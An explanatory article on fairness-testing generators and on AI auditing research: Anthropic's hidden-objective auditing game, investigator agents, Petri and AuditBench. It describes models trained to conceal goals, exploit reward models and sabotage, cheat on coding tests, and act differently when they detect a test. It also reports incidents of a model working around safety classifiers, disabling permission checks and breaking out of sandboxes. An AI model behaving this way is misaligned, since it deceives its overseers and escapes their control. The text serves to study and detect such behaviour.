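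Later generators move toward the threshold more directly. ADF and EIDIG, for example, use a neural network's gradients, which show how small changes to each attribute would affect the output. *MAFT* (2024) describes a generator that estimates gradients without access to the network's internals. It found nearly 15 times as many discriminatory inputs as the Aequitas generator but produced them 28 per cent more slowly.

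### Six classifiers, before and after retraining

Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex was the only protected attribute. One of the six was a support vector machine (SVM) that its developers had designed to be fair.

| Classifier | Hits in random testing | Hits in fully directed search | Discriminatory share of all inputs before retraining | Share after retraining |
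|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.5% | 70.3% | 3.86% | 2.89% |
| Ordinary SVM | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Neural network | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.39% | 0.28% |
| Random forest | 8.3% | 35.0% | 8.84% | 6.68% |
| Decision tree | 0.5% | 6.7% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| Ensemble | 8.2% | 37.9% | 7.73% | 6.06% |

The 70 per cent is a share of the inputs the search generated, most of which were close to discriminatory inputs it had already found. It shows that the search works well, but the fair SVM discriminated on only about 4 per cent of all possible inputs. That is still more than ten times the share for the ordinary SVM. Much of the improvement came simply from searching near known discriminatory inputs. On the fair SVM, even the random version of this local search reached 39 per cent, and the semi-directed version reached 65 per cent.

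The generator can also use the discriminatory inputs it finds to retrain the model being tested. It adds a random selection of them to the training data, trains a new model, and estimates from fresh random inputs what share are still discriminatory. If the share has fallen, it keeps the new model and tries again with a larger selection. Otherwise it stops.

Retraining reduced the share of discriminatory inputs by 43 per cent on average. The largest reduction, 94 per cent, was for the decision tree, which had discriminated on fewer than 1 in 200 inputs before retraining. The three classifiers with the most discriminatory inputs improved by only 22 to 25 per cent. Udeshi and colleagues do not report how retraining affected accuracy, which matters because an invented applicant has no recorded outcome to use as a label. They suggest letting several classifiers vote on the label, but leave the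 problem to others.

Retraining a network on discriminatory inputs found by later generators, such as ADF and EIDIG, doesn't remove all discrimination either. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) tested networks retrained this way and still found discriminatory inputs. Their tool joins two copies of a network and uses a constraint solver to search for a pair of applicants who differ only in the protected attribute but get different outputs.

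### A lender that passes the flip test

A flip test can miss discrimination entirely when another attribute stands in for the protected one. Imagine a lender that approves everyone in postcode 1 and rejects everyone in postcode 2:

| | Postcode 1 (approved) | Postcode 2 (rejected) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 people | 20 people | 80% |
| Group B | 20 people | 80 people | 20% |

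If a tester takes a rejected member of group B and changes only the group, the applicant still lives in postcode 2 and the lender still rejects them. None of the 200 possible flips changes a decision, so the causal score is 0. A fairness toolkit would find a disparity of 0.25, which fails the 80% rule.

Themis would normally also report a group score of 0. It fills in attributes independently, which removes the correlation between group and postcode that causes the harm. Both groups appear in each postcode equally often, so the system being tested approves half of each group. Galhotra and colleagues recognise this problem and let the user supply a realistic set of applicants instead. With the 200 people in the table, the group score would be 60 percentage points, but the causal score would still be 0.

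In 2016, Amazon's software excluded many minority neighbourhoods from free same-day delivery. It did not use race, but it used postcodes, which correlated strongly with race. A flip test changes only the protected attribute, so any model that lacks that attribute passes automatically, and a developer could pass by deleting one column. Passing is therefore of limited use in a legal dispute. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) note in *FlipTest* that US disparate impact law does not require the protected attribute to have caused the decision.

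One response is to change related attributes along with the protected one, as *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does for some of the programs it tests. For the lender, this could mean changing the postcode whenever the group changes. But someone has to decide which attributes to change and by how much.

In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) automate part of that decision. They use causal inference on the training data to choose the attribute most closely linked to the protected one, then let both vary. This improved existing generators in 93 per cent of 1,296 test cases. Some of the gain may come from the looser definition of a discriminatory input, since two applicants can now differ in both age and marital status, for example. A lender might also have a legitimate reason to consider the second attribute.

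FlipTest, by Black and colleagues, matches each member of one group with a member of the other instead of flipping anyone's group. It chooses the pairs so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible. In the lender's case, 20 people from each group pair up within postcode 1, and another 20 from each within postcode 2. The remaining 60 members of group B live in postcode 2, and their partners from group A live in postcode 1. The lender rejects all 60 and approves all their partners. FlipTest then ranks attributes by how much partners who received different decisions differ on them, and here postcode would rank first. This does not establish that the lender acted unfairly, and Black and colleagues treat the result as a starting point for further investigation.

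### Comparison with an auditing agent

Like an auditing agent, the fully directed search uses earlier results to decide what to try next. The pairs of discriminatory inputs it finds are easier to check than an agent's written finding, because anyone can run both inputs again and see that the decisions differ.

The search learns only how often to change each attribute and in which direction. The user has to supply the protected attribute, the threshold and the input format, whereas an auditing agent has to work out for itself what to vary. The generator also can't identify the cause of the discrimination it finds. Themis can test every combination of attributes in its schema, but it can't determine which differences are unfair. In the small loan program, it also flagged income, which a lender has good reason to consider.

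## How an auditing agent looks for a hidden goal

Anthropic's investigator agent is a well-documented example of how an auditing agent decides what to vary. Anthropic tested it on the chocolate-recommending model from its first auditing game, so it helps to know how the researchers built that model and how people found its hidden goal.

### Building the target

The target began as Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers generated many documents, written as blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, that described 52 invented errors in reward models as real findings. Training on these documents taught the model what it needed to know about the errors.

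A second stage of training taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors. To check that it had learned a general objective, the researchers tested it on the other five. Anthropic reports that they also tested it on new errors, which they told it about only at that point.

Without further training, the model readily admitted that it was pursuing a high score, so an auditor could have discovered the goal by asking. The researchers therefore trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. If confessing lowers the score, a model that pursues high scores has a reason not to confess, just as it has a reason to add chocolate to recipes.

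This makes the target hard to audit by conversation alone. But the documents that describe the errors remain in its training data, and an auditor who finds them has most of the information needed to identify the hidden goal.

### How people found the answer

The researchers who built the model kept its training secret from the four teams that investigated it. Each team first explored the model freely, then received one of the 52 behaviours to explain. The teams had different levels of access to the model, and only the three that succeeded had a sample of its training data.

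Talking with the model revealed many oddities but didn't explain them. When auditors asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of its answer themselves, as private notes about what to leave out, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. This was a strong clue to the objective, but it didn't reveal the list of errors.

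Finding the documents was the decisive step, because teams could then read the list of errors or prompt the model for everything it had learned about the subject. In the best-performing team, a single researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activations down into features, many of which people can describe in words.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from a game with only four teams, and notes that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault. In the imagined hiring model, for example, the supplier's data might contain thousands of applications with inflated scores for praise but no document that describes the preference, so an auditor would have to infer it from the examples.

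### The investigator agent at work

The investigator is a Claude model that can chat with the target, inspect its activations and search its training data. It forms hypotheses from what it finds, tests them and then writes a report. It can return to any of these activities at any point, as a human auditor would.

In one published run, the agent used an interpretability tool to look for ideas that were active inside the target model. From the results, it hypothesized that the target recommends bottled water too often. It then checked the target's behavior, which matched the hypothesis.

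The check was necessary because an active feature shows only that the target is representing an idea. A model answering a question about hotel minibars would probably have a feature for bottled water active even if it wasn't promoting bottled water. A confirmed habit is also only one of the 52 behaviours, so the agent still has to find out what connects them.

Anthropic published in full a much longer run in which an agent looks for a hidden goal. The run has 781 turns, each either a comment by the agent or one use of a tool. The agent could chat with the target, write the start of the target's answers, give it plain text to continue, search the training data by keyword or by meaning, and save notes to a memory file. It had no interpretability tools in this run.

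The agent first checked the file for earlier work. It found none and created a log, noting that the target had intentional alignment issues and that the agent's own task was to find the root cause and all the resulting behaviours. Knowing that there was something to find made the game easier than a real audit. The agent's first message to the target was "Hello! How are you today?"

The investigation then went as follows:

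| Turn | Finding or conclusion |
|---|---|
| 5–20 | General conversation, to look for obvious problems |
| 21–100 | Tests in many subject areas, with a growing list of odd behaviours |
| 30 | First explanation: training with a reward model has given the target a commercial bias |
| 126 | A search of the training data returns more than 175 matches for the odd behaviours and leads to a fictional study, "Thompson et al. Oxford 2024" |
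| 132 | Second explanation: the target has learned from fictional research |
| 288 | The data contain more fictional studies |
| 454 | When the target continues plain text outside the chat format, it writes social-media posts |
| 606 | A search by meaning finds descriptions of more than 25 further behaviours |
| 738 | The odd behaviours also occur in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting |
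| 779 | Final explanation: the target has learned from fabricated content in nearly every field |

The plain-text test at turn 454 was reasonable because the researchers had trained the target to keep its secret in its usual role as an assistant, and that training may not carry over to other roles. In a separate study of the same model, Anthropic's researchers had it write both sides of a conversation, and the simulated user sometimes asked pointed questions about what the assistant was concealing.

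By turn 132, the agent had almost solved the game. It had found that the target's odd behaviour matched fictional research on reward models, and it only had to conclude that the target does whatever it has learned that reward models rate highly. But at turn 738 the agent reasoned that research on reward models would never cover beekeeping or sewing, so the cause must be broader. This was a mistake, because a model with a general objective should pursue it in conversations about any subject.

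The final report still mentions the fictional studies, but only as part of a much larger body of fabricated content. It therefore describes what the target has read but never clearly identifies the target's goal. Even so, the published summary gives the agent's confidence in the root cause as 95 per cent.

The report also lists 139 behaviours. The researchers invented only 52 errors, so at least 87 entries must be repeats or something other than those errors. Bottled water appears twice, as items 1 and 47. Item 138 is an argument about where the behaviours came from. Item 100 is the target treating the year as 2025, which was probably correct at the time. The list includes real discoveries, such as the chocolate in savoury recipes, but a developer would need to retest every entry to identify them.

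### Solve rates and typical failures

To win the game, an agent has to uncover the hidden objective, and finding bottled-water promotion is not enough. The investigator succeeded in 13 per cent of single runs under conditions Anthropic considers realistic.

The agents often became fixed on an early hypothesis. At turn 30 of the long run, for example, the agent proposed a commercial explanation for the target's behavior, and it took about a hundred turns to change its mind. The target promotes bottled water and savings accounts, so an agent that looks for commercial bias will keep finding it, even though the target also inserts reminders to vote.

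Anthropic added an outer loop that runs many investigators in parallel and combines their findings, which raised the solve rate to 42 per cent. Separate runs can settle on different early ideas, so comparing their reports makes it easier to see that each has found only part of a pattern.

The agents also lost track of their work during long investigations, which human auditors seldom do. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long investigation the agent relies on its notes for much of what it has already learned. Because of such failures, Anthropic cautions that agents are imperfect stand-ins for human auditors, who might still benefit from a tool that makes little difference to an agent.

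Comparing the agents' 13 per cent directly with the human teams' three wins out of four would be misleading, because the people worked in teams and each team received one of the 52 behaviours as a starting point. The agent in the long run started with no known behaviours in its log.

The solve rates may also overstate how well the agent would do on other targets, because Anthropic used this game both to develop the agent and to test it. If a developer tries several sets of instructions and keeps the one that wins most often, some of the improvement may come from instructions that happen to suit a target whose secret is written down in its training data. Anthropic took measures to limit this effect but acknowledges that the results may not be representative.

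### Two companion agents

Anthropic's evaluation agent has a narrower task. A person describes a behaviour in words, and the agent designs a test for it, codes and runs the test, and analyses the results. Anthropic checked the agent on ten behaviours, giving it two models for each: one trained to show the behaviour and one unaltered. In 88 per cent of runs, the agent's test distinguished the two models.

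This agent is closer to a fairness toolkit than the investigator is, because the user names the property to measure. Unlike a toolkit, which needs a formula, the agent can work from a sentence such as "the model favours applicants who praise the supplier". It might write pairs of applications with and without the praise, then compare the scores.

The 88 per cent therefore measures how well the agent builds tests, not how often it would discover a fault that nobody had described. The failures were also concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so the agent's success rate is above the average for obvious behaviours and may be far below it for subtle ones.

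The other companion is a red-teaming agent, which tries to provoke bad behaviour without being told which behaviour to look for. It holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel and covers many situations briefly, while the investigator pursues one lead in depth. In tests, the red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

But the red-teaming agent achieved this by producing many transcripts that might contain a problem, and a person has to read them to decide which ones do. A toolkit's user instead does the hard work before the calculation, when choosing a statistic.

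Anthropic developed this agent for its assessment of Claude 4, where the agent found that the model tended to drift into expressions of "spiritual bliss" in long conversations. Nobody is likely to have written a test for that in advance. Anthropic later ran the agent on several of OpenAI's models, producing thousands of simulated interactions. The wider assessment found no acute cause for concern about sabotage, but some concern about misuse and sycophancy in every OpenAI model except o3.

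### From seed instructions to scores in Petri

Petri, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions announced in *Petri*, makes this kind of broad search available to other researchers. The user writes seed instructions in ordinary language, each describing a situation to explore. For the hiring model, a seed might tell the auditor to pose as a recruiter who wants older applicants screened out, and to see whether the model helps.

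An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation. It invents the company and the recruiter's messages, and if the target tries to use a tool, the auditor makes up the result. For example, the target might "send" a rejection letter and receive confirmation, although no letter exists. The auditor bases each message on what the target just did. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception or cooperation with misuse, so the user can review the worst-scoring conversations first.

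Anthropic applied Petri to 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, which produced deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse. The results show that the models can behave this way when an auditor tries to elicit it, but they don't reliably indicate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the seeds describe unusual situations and the auditor can keep pressing.

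The invented details also have to be believable, since the target might behave differently if it detects that the conversation is staged. In 2026, Anthropic published further work on how realistic Petri's transcripts look.

### Use in release decisions

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which describe its new models and their safety tests, rely heavily on an "automated behavioural audit" that works much like Petri. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method as it stood in April, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model conducts the sessions, and a separate judge model scores the target on about 30 aspects of behaviour. The investigator can simulate users and tools, write the start of the target's answers, and rewind a conversation to try something else. Anthropic also used Petri itself for external comparisons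 in its April card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic reports the main results relative to its earlier models. In June, it described the level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In July, it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 anyway, so a model does not have to match the best earlier score to be released.

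The audit is one part of a longer argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It gives four reasons:

- experience with its earlier models
- experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial
- the specific training that these models received
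- the alignment assessment, which includes the automated audit

Anthropic considers each reason enough to make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion depends on combining the reasons, which works only to the extent that they do not all fail together. Other claims in the argument concern whether monitoring and security measures would limit the damage if a model turned out to be misaligned.

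Anthropic has also tested whether its audit before release would catch a dangerous model. The company uses existing Claude models to help develop new ones, so a saboteur among them could do lasting harm. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe three models that they trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. The agent working alone found only one saboteur, so the person was needed to find the other two. None of the saboteurs tried to conceal what it was doing, so the test is weak evidence about whether an audit would catch a model with a hidden objective.

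Some of the most important evidence about Mythos 5.1 came from outside the automated audit. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Monitoring of use inside the company found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored, and a few thousand staged conversations could easily miss behaviour that rare. An external tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it.

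A broad audit can also give a more reassuring picture than a test aimed at one behaviour. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low. In a later test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the figure was 3.1 per cent. The test was designed to tempt the model, and most of the scenarios had no solution except escape, so the 39 per cent is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in normal work.

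For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to review each audit transcript for signs that the target was treating the situation as a test. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the target's internal activity links this awareness to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

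This figure does not show how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this effect, which is what a reader of the audit most needs to know. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it detects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, but the scores may still be a good guide if the awareness affects only minor choices.

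Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos 5.2 to be low, based on its alignment assessment as well as monitoring during training, internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the company accepts that the new model's capabilities weaken the part of its argument based on the alignment assessment, but believes the other evidence is more than sufficient. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries about presenting each assessment as a set of changes to the previous one. If every change looks small enough to dismiss, an argument can stay in use after it has stopped being credible.

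Outside investigators have also had trouble with AI agents. After a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Those agents were analysing incident records, not questioning a target, but the investigator in the 781-turn run similarly turned good evidence into a confident and mistaken report.

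## Which tools help an agent find hidden behaviour

The investigator in the 781-turn run had no interpretability tools, white-box tools that turn a model's activations into something an auditor can read. Other runs included them, and Anthropic reported in July 2025 that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning the game. But in 2026, agents in AuditBench, which has 56 targets instead of one, did best with tools that only send text to the target and read its replies. The findings are compatible because a tool's value depends heavily on the target's training and the auditor's access.

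### Taking the target out of its usual role

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing where each turn begins and whose it is. Training a model not to confess its hidden behaviour mostly affects what it writes in the assistant's turns, and several black-box tools exploit this.

Auditors had already used two of these tools, prefilling and text completion, on the chocolate-recommending model. In prefilling, the agent writes the start of the target's answer to draw out something the target would otherwise withhold. In text completion, the target continues plain text without any markers. In one such test, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their targets only the word "Dear" and let them write the rest.

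The agent can also end the text just after the marker that opens the user's turn. The target then writes the user's message, and the kind of user it writes depends partly on its training data. One AuditBench target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An agent that only chats with this target rarely notices the behaviour, because the agent would have to claim to work at Anthropic to trigger it. But when this target writes the user's turn, it produces users who say they are from Anthropic. An agent that sees this can pose as staff of different AI companies and compare the replies. With an automated version of the tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the target.

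### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a weighted sum of feature directions plus a remainder:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + r

Here x is the activation. Each d is the direction of one feature, a list of numbers as long as x that stays the same for every text. Each f is the strength of that feature in x, and r is the part of x that the sum doesn't capture. Training makes r small while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero.

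In a toy example, the activation (2.6, 0.9) equals 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0, 0.1). Two features are active, with strengths of 2 and 1, and the remainder is (0, 0.1).

Training doesn't name the directions it produces. To label one of these features, a person or another language model looks at the passages where it is strongest and describes what they have in common. If the passages all discuss laws about AI, the label might be "AI governance". The label is an interpretation and can be too broad or wrong.

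In AuditBench, the researchers ran each target on 50 fixed prompts and took the 50 strongest autoencoder features at every token. Because this was too much to read, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, removed features about syntax and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. The agent receives the remaining feature labels without their activation values, and it can't choose the prompts. The researchers used an existing autoencoder for the original Llama model, so the agent depends on some general feature being close to the planted behaviour.

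### Steering vectors and activation oracles

A steering vector changes the target's activations instead of reading them. AuditBench made one for honesty by giving the target two conversations that differed only in the last reply, which was honest in one and deceptive in the other, and subtracting the activation for the deceptive conversation from the activation for the honest one. The tool adds 0.75 times this difference to the target's activations at every token, and the agent reads the normal and steered replies side by side. A larger multiple brought out more evidence of the planted behaviours but made the replies less coherent.

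The researchers made a second kind of steering vector from prefills by taking the difference between answers that open like a confession and answers that open with a bland phrase, such as an offer to help.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Developers train it on examples from texts for which they already know the answer. The activation takes the place of a word in the oracle's input, beside a question such as "What language is this text in?" Being able to ask questions makes an oracle easy to use, but a question can also suggest a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple changes of wording moved their own oracles' scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also confidently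 made things up, as when one was asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks and invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

AuditBench includes another white-box tool, the logit lens, which converts an activation from an intermediate layer directly into a prediction of the next word, skipping the remaining layers.

### The 56 targets

All the AuditBench targets in the main results are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The 14 planted behaviours differ a lot in how often they appear. One target flatters every user, while another slightly favours Russia's interests, which shows only in discussions of policy.

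Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4. The chocolate-recommending model also learned from documents, so it resembles the document-trained models more than the transcript-trained ones.

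Without further training, many of these models were too easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9 per cent. They therefore built an automated interrogator to draw out confessions, and had another model rewrite the replies to reveal nothing. They used supervised fine-tuning to train half the models to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these models were more secretive.

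Each of the 14 hidden behaviours had four versions, which combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the target not to confess it, for 56 targets in total. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and each setting except the baseline added one tool. Each setting had 16 runs on each target, or 896 runs in total. A run succeeded if at least one of the investigator's ten guesses was correct.

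The researchers also found a fault that nobody had planted. A language model scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behaviour and found that some targets finished their answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened because about 11 per cent of the training pairs in the KTO data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment, so earlier postings give slightly different figures. In March, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues put the success rate for chat alone at about 37 per cent.

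### What each tool added

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 targets |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The helper is a second copy of Claude Haiku 4.5. It writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, using a hint if the agent gives one, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens doesn't include what its tools return, so an agent with a helper sees many more of the target's replies within the same limit. AuditBench didn't test a helper with ordinary chat, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the unusual prompt formats and how much from the number and variety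 of prompts.

The gains also depend on how the target was trained. On document-trained models, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after supervised fine-tuning and 82.6 per cent after KTO. Since the four types of target are equally common, the overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies about 31 per cent on transcript-trained models. This is probably because a document-trained model, given plain text to continue, tends to write something like the documents it learned from, so the agent can indirectly read the training data.

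White-box tools show a similar pattern on a smaller scale:

| Planted with | Trained against confession with | Average of the five white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | 6.7 points higher |
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Within 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Honesty steering lowers these averages. On the document-trained targets in the top row, it scored 11 points below the 40 per cent for chat alone, so the other four tools averaged about 51 per cent. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering were the strongest of the five. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of target.

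The models trained on transcripts and with KTO were the hardest to audit. The average success rate was 22.2 per cent. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 points. A developer who tested the tools only on the easiest group of models would have concluded that most of the tools work. Nobody knows which group a future model with a real hidden objective would resemble.

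The sparse autoencoder made a large difference for one behaviour: the target is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the version with document training and supervised fine-tuning, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The list of features included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the target on AI policy until the target revealed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

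This case favours the autoencoder, though, because the target was one of 12 that the researchers used to develop their tools and to choose how strictly to filter the features. Other tools also did better on it. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion once it had a helper.

### Why good evidence can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They gave each tool's outputs to a language model that had been told about the planted behaviour, and asked it whether each output would point an auditor towards that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

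Agents often use a tool too little or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never called the tool. Text completion with a helper reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents without the helper succeeded on those behaviours only about 15 per cent of the time. Agents with prefilling often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of the tool.

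A tool can also distract the agent from a method that works. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents that only had chat, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They were better at identifying a target that defers to users who are wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they identified the target that cares strongly about animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. The Petri scenarios in this test mostly concerned opportunities for sabotage, so they were a poor match for many of the planted behaviours.

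Honesty steering was more harmful because steered targets often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating them. The word "honesty" describes the pair of conversations that the vector came from and doesn't guarantee that a steered reply is true.

The remaining explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, an excellent clue for anyone who already knows the behaviour, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, the Petri summaries clearly described a target whose enthusiasm grew during a conversation, and the agents mistook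 this for sycophancy.

These are partly the limits of one small model. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, in which case a stronger investigator might use the same white-box tools more effectively.

### Natural language autoencoders

AuditBench did not test natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Such an autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. One of them, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

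FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A value of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The agent reads ordinary prose and doesn't need to think of a question first, which avoids the main weakness of activation oracles. But the descriptions regularly contain made-up details. For a couplet about a man, a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other means.

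The couplet also provides some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model is doing. The description at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference between them as a steering vector. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

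The tool has also helped explain a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such conversation, the model replied in Russian. The tool's descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the user wrote "vodka", the first plausible hint of the language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

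In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain knowledge that the model does not report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passages from books and asked when each was written. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the passage. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the passage alone, so the tool has less to add on this kind of test when the target is a strong model.

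Longer training doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on the book test rose early and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Training rewards any text that helps to rebuild the activation, and a quotation from the passage may do that better than a remark an auditor could use. They also built an improved version that reads several layers and earlier parts of the text, and is given an extra reward during training for true claims. It did better on most tests, but was no better at determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

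*Would this change your answer?* found that tools have a similar weakness in identifying causes in general. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary replies, such as coding mistakes, and edited the prompts to see which changes made each behaviour more or less common. Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would matter. It predicted no better when it could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. The tools' output usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which were already in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. For simple behaviours like these, an auditing agent would do better to edit the prompt and run the target again.

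### Searching the training data

Software can search training data by meaning. It converts the query and every document into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. The agent can so find a relevant document without guessing its exact words.

Training-data search was not among AuditBench's tools, and the evidence that it helps comes mainly from the chocolate-recommending model. In July 2025, Anthropic compared agents with different sets of tools on that model. According to a reading group's notes on the study, an agent seemed to need either search by meaning or interpretability tools to succeed, and the best set-up found the root cause in 44 per cent of runs.

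The interpretability tools in that study also depended on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, including the documents about reward models, but failed with one trained on data that lacked those documents. A sparse autoencoder learns features for ideas that are common in its training texts, so the first one may have helped mainly by giving agents another way to find the documents.

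Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Some agents could search all the target's training data, some only the pre-training data, and some none. Agents with only the pre-training data did better than agents with all the data. The pre-training-only agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data seemed to assume that the fault came from later stages of training and mostly searched there. Their weaker result is more realistic, because nobody in a real audit would know in advance which part of the data to remove.

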